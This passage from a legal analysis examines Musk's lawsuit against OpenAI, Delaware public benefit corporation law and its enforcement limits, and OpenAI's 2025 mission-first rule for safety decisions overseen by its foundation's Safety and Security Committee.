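On the first point, she relied on a change in the Restatement of Trusts. The 1959 version expressly denied standing to the settlor, the person who creates a charitable trust, but the 2012 version expressly allows it. She also cited *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and lung surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor alleged that the university had failed to appoint anyone with the right qualifications, and a California appeal court allowed the donor to sue.

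OpenAI argued that that case was different because the donor would have got the money back if the university broke the conditions. The judge replied that the money would instead have gone to another of the state university's medical schools.

The judge thought OpenAI's argument that California had not adopted the newer rule "collapses upon a quick review of California case law". That seems too harsh. California's Supreme Court relied on an earlier Restatement in *Holt*, and Traynor's remark there that some donors have an interest in a charitable trust was not needed to decide the case, which was about trustees. Lower California courts have used the newer rule, so the judge's prediction is reasonable, but the Supreme Court could still reject the rule.

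OpenAI's second argument was that Musk had suffered no injury from its alleged misuse of his money, because much of it had passed through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, and can then only advise the fund where to send it. OpenAI cited *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a federal appeal court rejected a donor's lawsuit over a fund's excessive fees.

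The judge thought it important that Musk had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so, whereas Pinkert had never had a right to advise where the money for fees should go. Wealthy Americans often give this way, and she thought a ruling for OpenAI would leave many charitable trusts unenforced.

Whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations was a disputed question of fact, so the judge left it for trial. OpenAI had argued that a condition could not create a trust if it only matched what the charity already did. The judge disagreed, because a gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust even though research is part of the hospital's ordinary work.

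### The evidence on both sides

The documents were awkward for OpenAI. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding it unless his co-founders committed to the nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman reassured him. That November, Brockman wrote in private notes that they could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a social purpose.) In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. After OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there.

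Musk's own conduct is also hard to reconcile with a firm condition that OpenAI must remain a nonprofit. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". He also negotiated for a majority stake in a for-profit version, which would have given him "unilateral control", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026). Musk could reply that discussing a change with a donor is different from making it after the donor has left, and he had insisted during the talks that OpenAI stay a "philanthropic endeavor".

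### Three weeks of trial and one answer

Only two of the 26 claims in Musk's November 2024 complaint, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, remained when the trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he had dropped his fraud claims days earlier to "streamline" the case. He sought as much as $134 billion, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm, and asked the court to remove Altman from the board. He also asked it to undo the for-profit structure, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

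Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, kept telling the jury that "you can't steal a charity". He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped paying when they refused, and sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI.

The jury never had to choose between these accounts, because the first question on its form was whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that he had a claim. The table compares the dates of the main events, most of them taken from the January ruling, with those limits.

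| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit arm, and Musk does not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the for-profit arm, and Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft", and makes his last payment |
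| 5 August 2021 | The trust claim is too late if Musk should have known of it before this date |
| 5 August 2022 | The unjust enrichment claim is too late if Musk should have known of it before this date |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have known the full extent of the change before 2023. In March 2019, for example, Altman had told him that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit", and there is no evidence that Altman told him how high the cap on profits was or how much the nonprofit had transferred. Musk also argued that the breach was complete only when the 2023 investment removed the caps. The judge had twice refused to dismiss the case as filed too late, because each side had some evidence for its version of events.

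On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims had been filed too late. The judge was already hearing evidence on remedies without them, and according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk's damages expert had been testifying for an hour when the clerk announced that the jury had finished. The jury was only advisory, so the judge made the final decision. She immediately adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI break the trust.

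The verdict was reasonable on this evidence. Musk wrote in 2020 that a company had captured the charity, so he was poorly placed to argue that he had no reason to investigate until 2023. His best reply is that he could suspect capture without knowing that the directors had broken a trust, particularly while the nonprofit still had formal control and investors' profits were capped.

### What nobody decided

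The lawyers immediately disagreed about how much the verdict meant. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called it "a substantive one" and told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". That goes too far. The jury answered a factual question about when Musk should have known of his claims, and had no need to decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Legal observers told Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) that the case still raised major questions about founders' promises and corporate accountability. Several legal questions also remain open:

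- Did Musk's gifts create a charitable trust, or did he give the money for OpenAI's general purposes?
- If there was a trust, did its terms require OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and share its technology?
- Did Altman and Brockman break it, and did they enrich themselves unjustly?
- Could a court remove a chief executive from the board, or unwind the structure of a company that investors valued at $852 billion?

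Another donor could still cite the January ruling on standing, but it is one trial judge's reading of California law, so it does not bind other judges.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quoted his warning against "creating a precedent to loot charities". The verdict created no such precedent, since it did not approve anything OpenAI had done. His appeal will be difficult because appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot. Chat GPT Is Eating the World put the chance of a reversal at "slim to none".

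The rest of the lawsuit may also delay the appeal. A losing party in federal court must usually wait to appeal until the judge has dealt with every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on those already decided. The judge in this case had postponed Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft to a second phase. On the day of the verdict, Swift (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing for both the appeal and that phase. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that in July the judge issued an order that could let the antitrust claims go ahead, though she seemed sceptical of them.

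### A competitor as plaintiff

Musk's suit against OpenAI is a strong example for anyone who wants to keep standing narrow. He owned a competing developer, xAI, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Undoing OpenAI's structure would have helped xAI whether or not it helped humanity. He did not ask for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity until April 2026, a few weeks before the trial. OpenAI had to defend itself for 21 months, and much of the trial was about which founder had wanted control.

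California's attorney general had refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, but the donor rule allowed him to sue anyway. If the attorney general is given control to protect charities from lawsuits like this one, a broad donor rule largely defeats that purpose.

A plaintiff's motives do not determine whether directors have broken their duty. Few disinterested people could afford to fight a company of OpenAI's size for nearly two years, so the private plaintiffs who can are likely to have a stake in the industry. The public also knows much more about how OpenAI's leaders treated its mission because Musk's lawsuit brought out Brockman's notes, Sutskever's deposition and the former directors' testimony. A state investigation might have kept that evidence confidential.

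### Too early or too late

The time limit makes it risky to rely on donors to sue. A donor who had sued in 2019 would have faced a strong defence, because the nonprofit still controlled the business and the Charter still came first in the investors' contracts. The jury found that by 2024 it was too late. If a charity changes its structure in small steps, its donors may never have one clear moment to sue. A new breach can start a new limitation period, but the donor then has to separate that breach from everything that came before.

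The time limit also depended on what Musk knew, even though the purpose he was trying to enforce was supposed to benefit everyone. His claims might have survived if he had been less attentive in 2020. Donors may die, settle or lose interest. Few other people could claim to have given OpenAI money on conditions like those Musk alleged, because it has relied mostly on investors since 2019.

California's attorney general has ten years to sue over charitable assets, while Musk had three. The state could therefore still have sued over the 2019 transfers when the jury found that Musk had sued too late, but its attorney general had chosen in October 2025 to negotiate terms with OpenAI.

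## Public benefit corporations: a duty to balance that the public cannot enforce

California's attorney general can take OpenAI's nonprofit to court, but the business that sells ChatGPT is a public benefit corporation (PBC). So is Anthropic, which has no parent charity. A PBC has stockholders, can pay them dividends and follows ordinary corporate law on most matters. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* contains the special rules for them in sections 361 to 368.

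Section 363 forbids nonprofits without stock, such as the OpenAI Foundation, from merging with a PBC. They can still own shares in one, as the Foundation does.

### Three interests, none of them first

Under section 362, a PBC's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost anything that has a good effect, or reduces a bad one, on some group or interest other than the stockholders in their role as stockholders. A theatre company could name the performance of new plays. Anthropic names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

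Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate. The statute does not rank or weight these interests. A PBC's directors therefore have no "primary" duty of the kind OpenAI described in its Charter, unless the certificate adds one.

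A bakery materially affects mostly its staff, customers and neighbours, but an AI developer may affect everyone. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If that is true, the fisherman in Ghana is materially affected, and Anthropic's directors must take his interests into account. The directors of an ordinary corporation may consider him only if doing so eventually benefits their stockholders.

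### A duty about the fisherman, but not to him

Under the first half of section 365(b), the PBC rules give a director no duty to anyone on the basis that they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Directors who ignore the fisherman break a duty, but they owe it to the corporation and its stockholders, so he cannot enforce it.

The second half of section 365(b) is the safe harbor for decisions that involve the balance. It treats a director as having satisfied her fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if she was informed, had no personal interest in the outcome, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

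Suppose a developer's board is deciding whether to run a three-month safety test that would cost $4 billion in lost sales. The directors question the testers, read a memo on how an accident could affect outsiders, and vote five to four to skip the test. None of them gains anything from the decision that other stockholders do not. The safe harbor probably protects the five who voted to skip the test, and it would equally have protected a majority that voted to run it from a suit by an angry investor.

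Section 365(c) covers conflicts of interest and the consequences of a breach. A director's shares in the company do not by themselves create a conflict in balancing decisions, unless they would also create one at an ordinary corporation. So the chair of the board could own $40 million of stock and still vote on releasing a model. She would be in a weaker position if she were promised those shares on condition that the model shipped before the end of December, because that reward would depend on one outcome and other stockholders would not share it.

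The rest of section 365(c) makes it unlikely that directors will ever pay damages for failing to balance. If directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the usual certificate clause that protects careless directors from damages can protect these directors too. The same rule applies when the company decides whether it may cover their legal costs. A company can write into its certificate that a failure to balance does count as bad faith or disloyalty. Until 2020, directors had this protection only if the certificate gave it to them.

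### The board sets its own exam

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, supplies facts based on those standards, and assesses the result.

The statute allows a developer's board to measure benefit to humanity by the number of people who use its chatbot, and to report success on that basis. It also allows the board to use the number of serious accidents, or the share of models that outside testers examined before release. A company has to publish the report or use an outside standard only if its certificate or bylaws require it. ABC News reported experts' concern that Anthropic's structure leaves the company wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society.

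The report does at least give stockholders evidence they can use against the board. If the directors set a target of testing every model for biological risks and then admit that they tested half, a stockholder has better evidence than ClientEarth had against Shell.

### Who owns enough stock to sue

Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the plaintiffs need either 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The table assumes that all of a company's shares are worth the same.

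| Company | Value of 2% | Stock the plaintiffs need |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, worth $800 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion (2%) |
| The same company once listed | $16 billion | $2 million (0.00025%) |
| Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million (about 0.00013%) |
| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million (2%) |

OpenAI is in the position of the first company. It filed confidential paperwork for a share offering in June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), but was still unlisted in mid-November. At its $852 billion valuation, 2% is about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake easily meets that threshold. An engineer with $5 million of OpenAI shares would need about 3,400 colleagues with the same amount to reach it.

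The rule's provision for listed companies began to apply to Anthropic when it listed as a $1.5 trillion company (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). It had sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). About 24,100 shares were worth $2 million at the first price, and about 17,900 at the second. Two thousand people with $1,000 each could also reach $2 million by pooling their holdings.

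Listing therefore makes lawsuits much easier, but only for shareholders. The fisherman could join the 2,000 by buying $1,000 of shares, but he would then be suing as an investor. In a derivative suit, he would also need to have owned the shares when the directors made the decision he was challenging.

Read literally, section 367 prevents even an attorney general from suing over the balance, since the state usually owns no shares. This is a large change from charity law. An attorney general could still act on other grounds, such as fraud or a broken agreement with the state. The ownership threshold does not apply to lawsuits about self-dealing, so a stockholder with a single share could challenge the chair's $40 million reward.

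Most investors who can sue have little reason to sue on humanity's behalf, because winning might cost them money. A diversified investor could be an exception, since a pension fund with shares in 5,000 companies may lose more from a catastrophe than it gains from one developer's profits. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a stockholder argued that Meta's directors should consider such investors. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, rejected the claim because directors serve the value of their own company. The argument might have a better chance against a PBC's directors, because the fund could say that the company's conduct materially affects it and everyone else.

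Anthropic's new stockholders also have little power to vote the directors out. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives its co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a trust elects most of the board. Voting at a general meeting, the alternative the judge suggested to ClientEarth, would therefore not help them much.

### A rescue that cost stockholders most of their company

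The first Delaware decision on the duties of PBC directors came thirteen years after the statute and involved MPower Financing, an unlisted PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. MPower's agreements with its own lenders required it to hold $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it was having trouble raising the money.

Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, had lent MPower nearly $109 million and owned about 25% of its common stock. The day before the deadline, they offered MPower $20 million. In return, they wanted the right to convert their existing loans into shares at $2.04 each, later raised to $2.25, when investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85% and shrink everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%.

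The board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser. The adviser invited competing offers and allowed nine days for them. Stockholders with more than half the shares wrote to object and asked for a vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March 2025 without a stockholder vote, and stockholders with nearly 30% of the common stock sued.

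Cook (2026), a judge of the Court of Chancery, dismissed *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* on 29 July. The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 decision under which directors who sell control of an ordinary company must try to get the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because a duty to concentrate on price would contradict their statutory duty to balance.

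Under *Revlon*, judges also review a sale of control more closely than an everyday business decision, and Cook thought this closer review might still apply to PBCs. Under what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a judge might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. That test would be stricter than the business judgment rule but would not let the judge choose the best deal. Cook did not decide whether it applies, because the safe harbor was enough to decide the case.

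The plaintiffs conceded that the committee members had no personal interest and had not been grossly negligent, but complained that the adviser had not searched thoroughly enough for a better deal. Cook replied that this concerned only the stockholders' money, and that a plaintiff has to allege facts about all three interests to show that PBC directors were not reasonably informed. In a later brief the plaintiffs argued that the committee had not balanced the interests at all, but they had not put this in their complaint and had no facts to support it. They could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing, but did not.

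*Drakes Landing* did not test a claim that a board betrayed its company's public benefit. Nobody alleged that the rescue hurt students or took MPower away from its mission, and the company might have defaulted on its debts without the money. A stockholder who accuses an AI developer's board of abandoning humanity would be making that untested claim.

Some of Cook's reasoning would help that stockholder. If directors must be informed about all three interests, those who study the revenue from a new model for two months and never ask what it could do to outsiders might lose the safe harbor. She should ask for the board papers first and base her complaint on them.

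His reading of the last condition would hurt her case. He compared a decision that no sensible person would approve to corporate waste, a financial test met only when the company got nothing for what it gave. A developer that closes its safety team to win a $50 billion contract has received something, so its decision would not be waste, even if it did great damage to the public benefit. A later judge could reasonably conclude that "ordinary, sound judgment" should mean more than this when the complaint is about the public benefit, particularly because the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* never argued the point.

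Cook also considered directors who "utterly failed to attempt to" balance. A plaintiff could conceivably call that bad faith, he wrote, but section 365(c) seems to rule out damages on that ground if the directors had no conflict of interest. Because the safe harbor treats directors as having done their duty, it also protects anyone accused of helping them breach that duty, so the claim against the two funds failed as well. An investor that had pressed an AI developer's board to cancel a safety test could be protected in the same way.

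Law firms that advise companies mostly welcomed the decision. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco expected it to give boards "significant protection and flexibility". All three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, whose lawyers are named on Anthropic's registration statement. Wachtell Lipton (2026) warned that choosing the form "is not a free pass", and advised directors to keep a clear record that they considered the relevant interests. The advice is sensible, but a board can keep such a record without changing any of its decisions.

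The ownership rule can also make deals like MPower's harder to challenge. Section 367 counts shares on the day of the lawsuit, and a similar conversion could cut a stockholder's stake in an unlisted PBC from 5% to about 1%. If she had not sued by then, she would need other stockholders to join her before she could challenge how the directors balanced the interests in that deal.

### Benefit enforcement proceedings in other states

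Most other states with such companies call them benefit corporations and follow a model law from B Lab, a nonprofit that also certifies businesses. By the end of 2019, 37 states and the District of Columbia had some version of the form, according to *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* by Brown, Downing and colleagues.

The model law has stricter reporting requirements than Delaware's. Companies must measure themselves against a standard written by an independent party and explain any change of standard from one year to the next. Enforcement varies widely. Rhode Island fines a company $25 for a late report, while Minnesota revokes its benefit corporation status. Brown and colleagues found that all of Minnesota's active benefit corporations had filed their reports in 2016, possibly because of that threat.

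Anyone who claims that the company has neglected its public benefit must bring a benefit enforcement proceeding. The company itself, its directors and sufficiently large stockholders can usually bring one. In the District of Columbia, so can other people whom the company names in its articles or bylaws (FindLaw, *§ 29-1303.05. Right of action*). A company could in theory name an environmental group or a patients' association, but ordinary members of the public cannot sue unless the company names them.

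The remedies are limited too. Under the model law and the versions that Massachusetts and New Hampshire enacted, a benefit corporation does not owe damages for failing to create a public benefit. A plaintiff can ask the judge to order the company to do something or stop doing something. California adds a provision on litigation expenses, which matters because a plaintiff who wins only an order has no damages to pay her lawyers with.

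No court appears to have ruled for the plaintiff in one of these proceedings. The plaintiff came closest in *Pirron v. Impact Makers*, a 2019 Virginia case. Michael Pirron had founded Impact Makers, a consulting company that promised its profits to charity. A nonprofit owned all the voting shares, which carried no right to any money, and Pirron had a permanent seat on its board with a veto over important changes. He alleged that he used the veto to stop the volunteer directors from paying themselves and giving executives larger bonuses.

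In April 2019 the other directors sold the nonprofit's voting shares to a new company for $1,000. A valuation the year before had put Impact Makers at $18.1 million, but a lawyer advised that shares without a right to profits had no economic value. The sale ended Pirron's veto. He sued, alleging among other things that the directors had breached their duty to consider everyone the company affected. Within about two months the two sides reached a settlement that reversed the sale and restored his authority.

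Pirron got what he wanted, but no judge decided what the directors' duty required. He was also in a much better position than most people who care about a company's mission, because he was an insider with a seat that the sale had made worthless. The case is still a useful warning that control of a mission can be worth a great deal to whoever takes it, even if an accountant would price it at almost nothing.

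Lee (2018), in *Benefit Corporations*, proposed a way for judges to assess liability in these proceedings, but judges have had very little occasion to use it.

### Freedom to turn down money

The best argument for the PBC is that it protects directors from investors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this for ABC News with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a PBC could have considered that. After *Drakes Landing*, an AI developer's board can be fairly confident about turning down the highest bidder over its poor safety record.

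The difference is smaller outside a sale. The business judgment rule already lets an ordinary company's directors delay a dangerous model, as long as they can say that an accident would be bad for business. Giving any other reason is risky. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two men who controlled Craigslist, the classified advertising site, said their measures against eBay, a minority stockholder, protected the site's public-spirited culture. The Court of Chancery struck down the main measure because a for-profit corporation could not pursue that aim at its stockholders' expense. A PBC's directors have more freedom to state such a reason, and can record in the minutes that they are giving up $4 billion to protect people with no stake in the company.

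Investors seem to tolerate this. *To B or not to B* (2017) reports that Laureate, a chain of for-profit universities, became the first benefit corporation to register for a stock market listing. The law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). The form evidently does not prevent a developer from raising enormous sums, although buyers may have expected the public benefit to cost them little.

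Critics object that directors gain this freedom without having to answer to the people they are supposed to help. In the earlier example of the medical model, the safe harbor would cover all three of the board's choices. In *"Profit, People, Planet" Perverted*, Hacker (2016) asked how to hold benefit corporations accountable to their intended beneficiaries. Berle had a similar concern in the 1930s.

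The critics are right that the PBC form does not protect the public from directors who want more profit. It only shields directors who want to serve humanity from stockholders who want more profit. Stockholders can also vote to end the arrangement. Brown and colleagues report that MicroVest, an investment firm that supports small borrowers in poorer countries, chose a related Delaware form in 2019 partly because changing its mission would take a two-thirds vote. PBCs had similar protection until Delaware removed it in 2020. A PBC can now become an ordinary corporation with the approval of its board and a simple majority of the voting shares, unless its certificate sets a higher threshold.

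Still, an ordinary corporation gives the public no more rights than a PBC does, and gives its directors less room to refuse profit. A PBC compares less well with a charity, whose directors have no stockholders to satisfy and must answer to an attorney general. A developer that needs investors' money but wants to promise more than to balance interests has to add the promise to its certificate of incorporation, as OpenAI did for safety decisions in 2025.

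## The mission-first rule for safety decisions at OpenAI

The directors of OpenAI Group, the PBC that sells ChatGPT, must consider only the company's mission when they decide a question of safety or security. PBC directors must normally weigh stockholders' financial interests too, but OpenAI Group's directors may not do so on these questions. OpenAI accepted this rule in October 2025 so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would let it reorganise.

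OpenAI had a strong reason to agree. In late 2024 it had raised $6.6 billion that would convert to debt unless it became a more conventional business, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had been reviewing its plans for a year with outside lawyers and a financial adviser. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The next day Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with largely the same list of about 20 commitments.

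Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An official elected only by Delaware's voters therefore represents people all over the world in court.

### How the foundation controls the company

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group but controls it through special shares, called Class N. As long as the foundation holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors and, according to OpenAI, can replace them at any time. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell most of its business or give other shares a vote on directors.

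Not for Private Gain pointed out that the new certificate of incorporation lets other stockholders remove directors too. They need a two-thirds vote and can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. This threat is fairly weak for now. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The foundation would then choose the replacement. But the foundation's percentage will shrink if the company issues more shares, and a director who expects to be voted out may be less willing to turn down revenue.

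The foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares. California's attorney general would get at least 21 days' notice before the foundation agreed to a change of control or a material reduction in its rights, and could hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the proposal.

### Only the mission

The memorandum describes a clause in OpenAI Group's certificate that requires the board to consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The clause also covers everything the foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides.

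This puts the mission first, which is different from putting safety first. Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security", and in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Bonta promised that "safety will be prioritized". But the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and people can benefit from an early release. In the earlier medical model example, a director who trusted the optimistic testers could vote for full release because it would save 2 million lives. The clause only prevents her from doing so for the sake of the share price.

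A director can also argue that the mission needs money. OpenAI's lawyers told California in May 2025 that a developer without enough capital would fall behind companies with no charitable purpose. If that is right, a director could vote to skip a safety test because sales lost to testing would help a more reckless rival. She would be treating revenue as a means to the mission, which the clause does not clearly forbid. A judge would find it hard to tell whether she sincerely believed this or was using it as an excuse, unless there was evidence of a financial motive, such as an email about the share price.

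Neither agreement defines "safety and security issues". Publishing a model's weights clearly raises such an issue, while setting a subscription price ordinarily does not. Lobbying against a safety law is harder to classify, and Not for Private Gain regretted that the clause did not explicitly cover it. If directors treat a decision as purely commercial, they go back to balancing three interests, so whoever classifies the decision largely determines which rule applies.

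An investor might also challenge the clause by arguing that OpenAI cannot opt out of balancing for safety decisions. Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires PBC directors to balance competing interests, and a certificate may not contradict the statute. The memorandum relies on section 141(a), which puts a corporation's board in charge of its business except where the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. Before the agreement, Not For Private Gain had also assumed that a certificate could modify a PBC director's default duties. No court appears to have decided the point, but the clause would probably survive because Delaware gives companies wide freedom in writing their certificates and investors could read this one before they bought shares.

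### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees how the whole group develops and deploys models, and can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

OpenAI also promised a contract between the company and the foundation that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get.

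The public cannot check exactly how far these powers go, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that gives the committee its authority. Not for Private Gain also doubted that part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without a full-time staff. The foundation can demand the people and resources it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge, and the foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree. Whether the committee has enough help is therefore largely up to the foundation's directors.

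### Tracing one release decision

In an earlier example, a PBC's board voted five to four to skip a three-month safety test that would have cost $4 billion in lost sales. The safe harbor probably protected the majority. Suppose OpenAI Group's board faces the same choice.

A director of OpenAI Group has to ask whether the test serves the mission. She may consider patients who would wait longer for a useful model, strangers an accident could hurt, and perhaps what OpenAI could do for humanity with the $4 billion. She must not count the money as a loss to stockholders. She must also inform herself, so she should read the testers' report and ask what the test might find.

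A foundation director on the committee owes her duties to the foundation and its mission, so she has to decide whether to insist on the test, whatever the company's board prefers. If she approves the release without looking at the evidence, she may breach her duty of care. She also has to be careful that the foundation's own wealth doesn't sway her. Its stake was worth nearly $200 billion in 2026, and it will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that this would encourage the foundation to favour speed. Approving a release to increase the foundation's wealth would defeat the purpose of having a separate committee, even though more wealth would mean more money for charity.

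The foundation's other directors have a less immediate job. They have to notice if the company's directors repeatedly put profit ahead of the mission in safety decisions, and then consider replacing them.

Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. For the test itself, the clause makes their position easier, because both roles require them to think only of the mission. Their duties can diverge on related questions:

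- Is the decision about safety at all? As company directors they may balance if it is not, while as foundation directors they must still put the mission first.
- How many staff should the company lend to the committee? The company pays for them and the foundation benefits.
- Should the foundation remove company directors who skipped the test? Those directors would be voting on their own conduct.

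In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a person who sits on two companies' boards owes undiluted loyalty to both. Two directors of UOP also worked for its majority owner, Signal. They used UOP's information to work out that Signal could profitably pay up to $24 a share for the rest of UOP, but did not tell UOP's other directors, who recommended a deal at $21.

When the duties conflict, a director on both of OpenAI's boards should disclose the conflict and leave the decision to colleagues who do not share it. Only two of the foundation's eleven directors are free of this conflict. The memorandum requires directors on both boards to take annual training on their duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, although the foundation is supposed to supervise the company.

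### Who could sue

| Complaint | Who could bring it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors let profit influence a safety decision | The foundation, and possibly other stockholders | The foundation's board is mostly the same people, and the ownership threshold might exclude small stockholders |
| The company released a model without the committee's approval | The foundation, under its contract | Its board would have to agree to sue |
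| Foundation directors neglected their supervision | Either attorney general, or a fellow director | The business judgment rule, and little public evidence |
| OpenAI broke the memorandum | California's attorney general, in San Francisco Superior Court | Several commitments are vague |

The contract is the easiest of these to enforce. A judge could determine whether the committee had approved a release, which doesn't require deciding what is good for humanity, and could order the company to wait for that approval. The two directors who sit only on the foundation's board could probably also sue their colleagues under California's rule in *Holt*, though neither director acting alone could start a lawsuit in the foundation's name.

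The memorandum gives California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, less power over the mission-only clause than one might expect. OpenAI represented that the certificate "contains a provision" with this rule. Deleting the provision would plainly break the agreement, but if directors merely ignored it, OpenAI could reply that the certificate still contained it. Bonta could answer that nobody negotiates for a rule that directors may disregard, and a judge might well agree. It would be safer, though, to sue the foundation's directors, whose own duty to the mission is explicit, for failing to replace the people who broke the rule. Not for Private Gain reads the arrangement similarly and says the attorneys general could also intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

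An ordinary user of ChatGPT is not a party to the memorandum or the contract, and cannot sue on either.

### Does the 2% threshold apply?

Whether other stockholders could sue depends largely on section 367, which sets a minimum ownership stake for suits over the balancing requirement. Because OpenAI is unlisted, that minimum comes to about $17 billion of its stock.

As worded, section 367 probably does not cover a breach of the mission-only clause. A stockholder who complains that directors considered profit in a safety decision is claiming that they balanced interests when the certificate prohibited it, not that they balanced them badly. Stockholders have long been able to sue over breaches of a company's certificate, even if they own only one share.

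The directors could reasonably reply that the clause is just OpenAI's way of setting the balance for one kind of decision, with all the weight on the mission. Delaware's legislature wanted to protect PBC directors from small stockholders who disagree with them about the public benefit, and that protection would do little if a plaintiff could avoid it by relabelling her claim.

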